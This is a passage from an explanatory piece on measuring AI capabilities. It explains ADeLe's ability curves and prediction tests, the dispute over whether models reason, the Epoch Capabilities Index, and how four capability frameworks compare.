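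Separate scales can show a weakness that an average hides. In an example from the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model's average ability (2.25) is well above the average demand (1.25), but the model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the demand is 4.

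### Reading ability from a curve

Zhou and colleagues measure an ability using only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability. They calculate how often the model succeeds at each level of that demand and fit a smooth curve, which falls as the demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. A simple version of its curve is

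chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*d* − 4.3))

where *d* is the demand of the question. At *d* = 4.3 the exponent is zero, so the chance is 1 ÷ 2. The ability of 4.3 is the published figure, but the steepness of this curve is invented to keep the sums easy. The table applies it to the 3,785 questions behind the real curve.

| Demand level | Questions | Chance of success | Expected correct answers |
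|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 91% | 52 |
| 3 | 663 | 79% | 521 |
| 4 | 2,366 | 57% | 1,359 |
| 5 | 699 | 33% | 232 |

The model would get 2,164 questions right, or 57%. (The real figure was 62%, so the real curve has a somewhat different shape.) If someone made the test harder by including every level 5 question 500 times, the expected score would drop to about 33%. But the model's chance of success at each level would stay the same, so its ability would still be 4.3.

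This is the main advantage over a percentage score, which depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. An ability estimate also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, whereas an IQ depends on the norm sample. But the questions at each level still have to be reasonably typical. If a new set of level 4 questions were harder in a way the guides don't cover, the estimate would change.

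Across the 15 profiles, larger models generally scored higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason scored higher on logical and quantitative reasoning. Reasoning models were also better at understanding other minds, even those with only 7 billion parameters.

### Predicting success on new questions

If the scales capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a small prediction program for each model, using only the questions' ratings and whether the model had answered them correctly. They tested each program on questions left out of its training data. In harder versions of the test, they left out whole tasks or benchmarks.

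They scored the predictions by how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

| Questions to predict | Score | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

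For comparison, the researchers trained a language model to predict success from the wording of the questions. It did about as well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new ones and dropped more sharply on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something general about difficulty. A score of 0.75 still means the program puts one pair in four in the wrong order, so it is not reliable enough for a single important question.

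Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, describes the method as about 88% accurate. This figure appears to be the separation score of 0.88 for GPT-4o, the most predictable of the models. It doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

All 15 models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the most capable was OpenAI's o1. The battery contains few questions at level 5 or above, so the strongest models' ability estimates are partly extrapolated from easier questions. A model like GPT-6 Astra might solve nearly everything in the battery. Its success rate would then never fall to 50%, and its ability estimate would be close to a guess.

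ADeLe also provides little evidence about spatial reasoning. All the questions are text, and the guides don't fully cover navigation. The spatial curves are based on only about 620 questions, and for several models they fitted poorly because so few of the questions were easy. A model with a good ADeLe profile could therefore still fail to count the boxes in a stack.

### From whether models reason to how much

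In a supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues apply their ratings to the dispute about whether language models can reason. They argue that researchers have often reached opposite conclusions because they used tests with very different demands. The table gives some of their examples.

| Test | What people concluded | Typical reasoning level | What else made it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
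| SVAMP, simple word problems | Models can reason | About 1 | Very little |
| MATH500, contest problems | Models can reason | 2–3 | Mathematical knowledge |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | Models can reason | About 3 | Expert knowledge |
| Apple's puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi | Models can't reason | 2–4 | Length and unfamiliarity |
| OlymMATH Hard, olympiad-style problems | Models can't reason | Mostly 4 | Mathematical knowledge |
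| USAMO 2025, olympiad proofs | Models can't reason | 4–5 | Long proofs and mathematical knowledge |

A single model's results can support both sides. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a school arithmetic test with low demands. It scored 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH and 13.3% on the harder half. Its reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5, close to the demands of the harder problems. When demand is close to ability, a small rise in demand causes a large drop in success, so the low score doesn't mean the model had stopped reasoning.

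This explanation works well for the mathematics tests. It also shows why it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat a high score on anything labelled "reasoning" as evidence of strong reasoning. GPQA Diamond, for example, is harder than the full GPQA test mostly because it requires more specialist knowledge. Its reasoning demands are, if anything, slightly lower.

The explanation is less complete for Apple's puzzles. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse in accuracy mainly to volume, because adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi makes the solution longer without requiring deeper reasoning. But models also failed the river puzzle when the solution took only 11 trips. According to the supplement, this puzzle makes other demands, such as keeping track of which characters can be together, which many people would also call reasoning. Someone who thinks reasoning includes carrying out a long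 plan without mistakes could also object to treating length as separate from reasoning.

The ratings can't show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or remembered it. Atypicality is meant to help, since a model is less likely to have memorised an unusual question. But GPT-4o judges how unusual a question is from its text, without seeing the tested model's training data. Asking how much models reason is better than asking whether they can, but ADeLe measures something slightly different, the demands of the questions they get right.

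### The Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the group's index of benchmark results in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169.

Fable 5.2's score of 174 on the index can't be read as an IQ, because the index's two fixed points, 130 and 150, are scores that Epoch AI assigned to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. An IQ of 174 would be nearly five standard deviations above the human average, and about one person in 2.5 million would exceed it. If Epoch AI had chosen 0 and 100 as the fixed points, Fable 5.2 would score 220 and the order of the models would be the same. Similarly, MPT-30B's score of exactly 100 doesn't make that 2023 model as intelligent as the average person.

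Differences between models are more meaningful. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Extending the trend to mid-November 2026 gives a score of 168, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174 for the next leading model. Fable 5.2 was near the top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend.

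Small differences in score mean less because they can fall within the margin of error. In data from August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, each with a margin of error of about three points either way.

The index also can't show what a model is bad at. GPT-5.4 scores 156.5, Claude Opus 4.6 155.0 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.1. Their order was reversed on Spatial-IQ's box-counting task, though this may be chance because their index scores are so close. But all three did far worse than people on that task, and their index scores gave no sign of this gap.

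### Comparing the four

| | What the number means | How people enter | What happens at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI score | Share of points for ten abilities | As an assumed well-educated adult | Stops at 100% |
| DeepMind's framework | Share of people outperformed on each faculty | As a representative sample, once tested | Stops once a system beats everyone in the sample |
| ADeLe | Demand level at which a model succeeds half the time | Through an untested rule of thumb | Has no limit, but needs harder questions |
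| Epoch Capabilities Index | Position relative to other models | Not at all | Has no limit, but needs harder benchmarks |

ADeLe has the best evidence of validity, because Zhou and colleagues showed that its ratings predict results on tasks and benchmarks they had held back. The AGI score and DeepMind's framework rely instead on extensive research into human abilities. Measurement invariance is again a problem, because that research doesn't establish that the same categories suit language models. People with a good memory for facts, for example, normally have some ability to form new memories, but GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and zero for storing anything new. Burnell and colleagues accept that some human faculties may not matter for AI, and that AI systems may have abilities that people lack. Zhou and colleagues avoid assuming that people and models share a structure of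 abilities.

DeepMind's plan is the best of the four for comparing models with people, but it needs data. In the meantime, the AGI score is a reasonable checklist if readers look at the ten separate results. The score is meant to show when a system has reached a fixed standard, so its ceiling isn't a flaw. A ceiling is a bigger problem for tracking progress, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is better for that as long as Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks that the best models can't yet solve.

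Researchers could also combine ADeLe with DeepMind's framework by giving ADeLe's questions to the kind of sample that Burnell and colleagues describe. They could then replace the rule of thumb with measured success rates, which would show whether only one person in 1,000 can answer a level 4 question or whether most people can, as with the Sally–Anne test.
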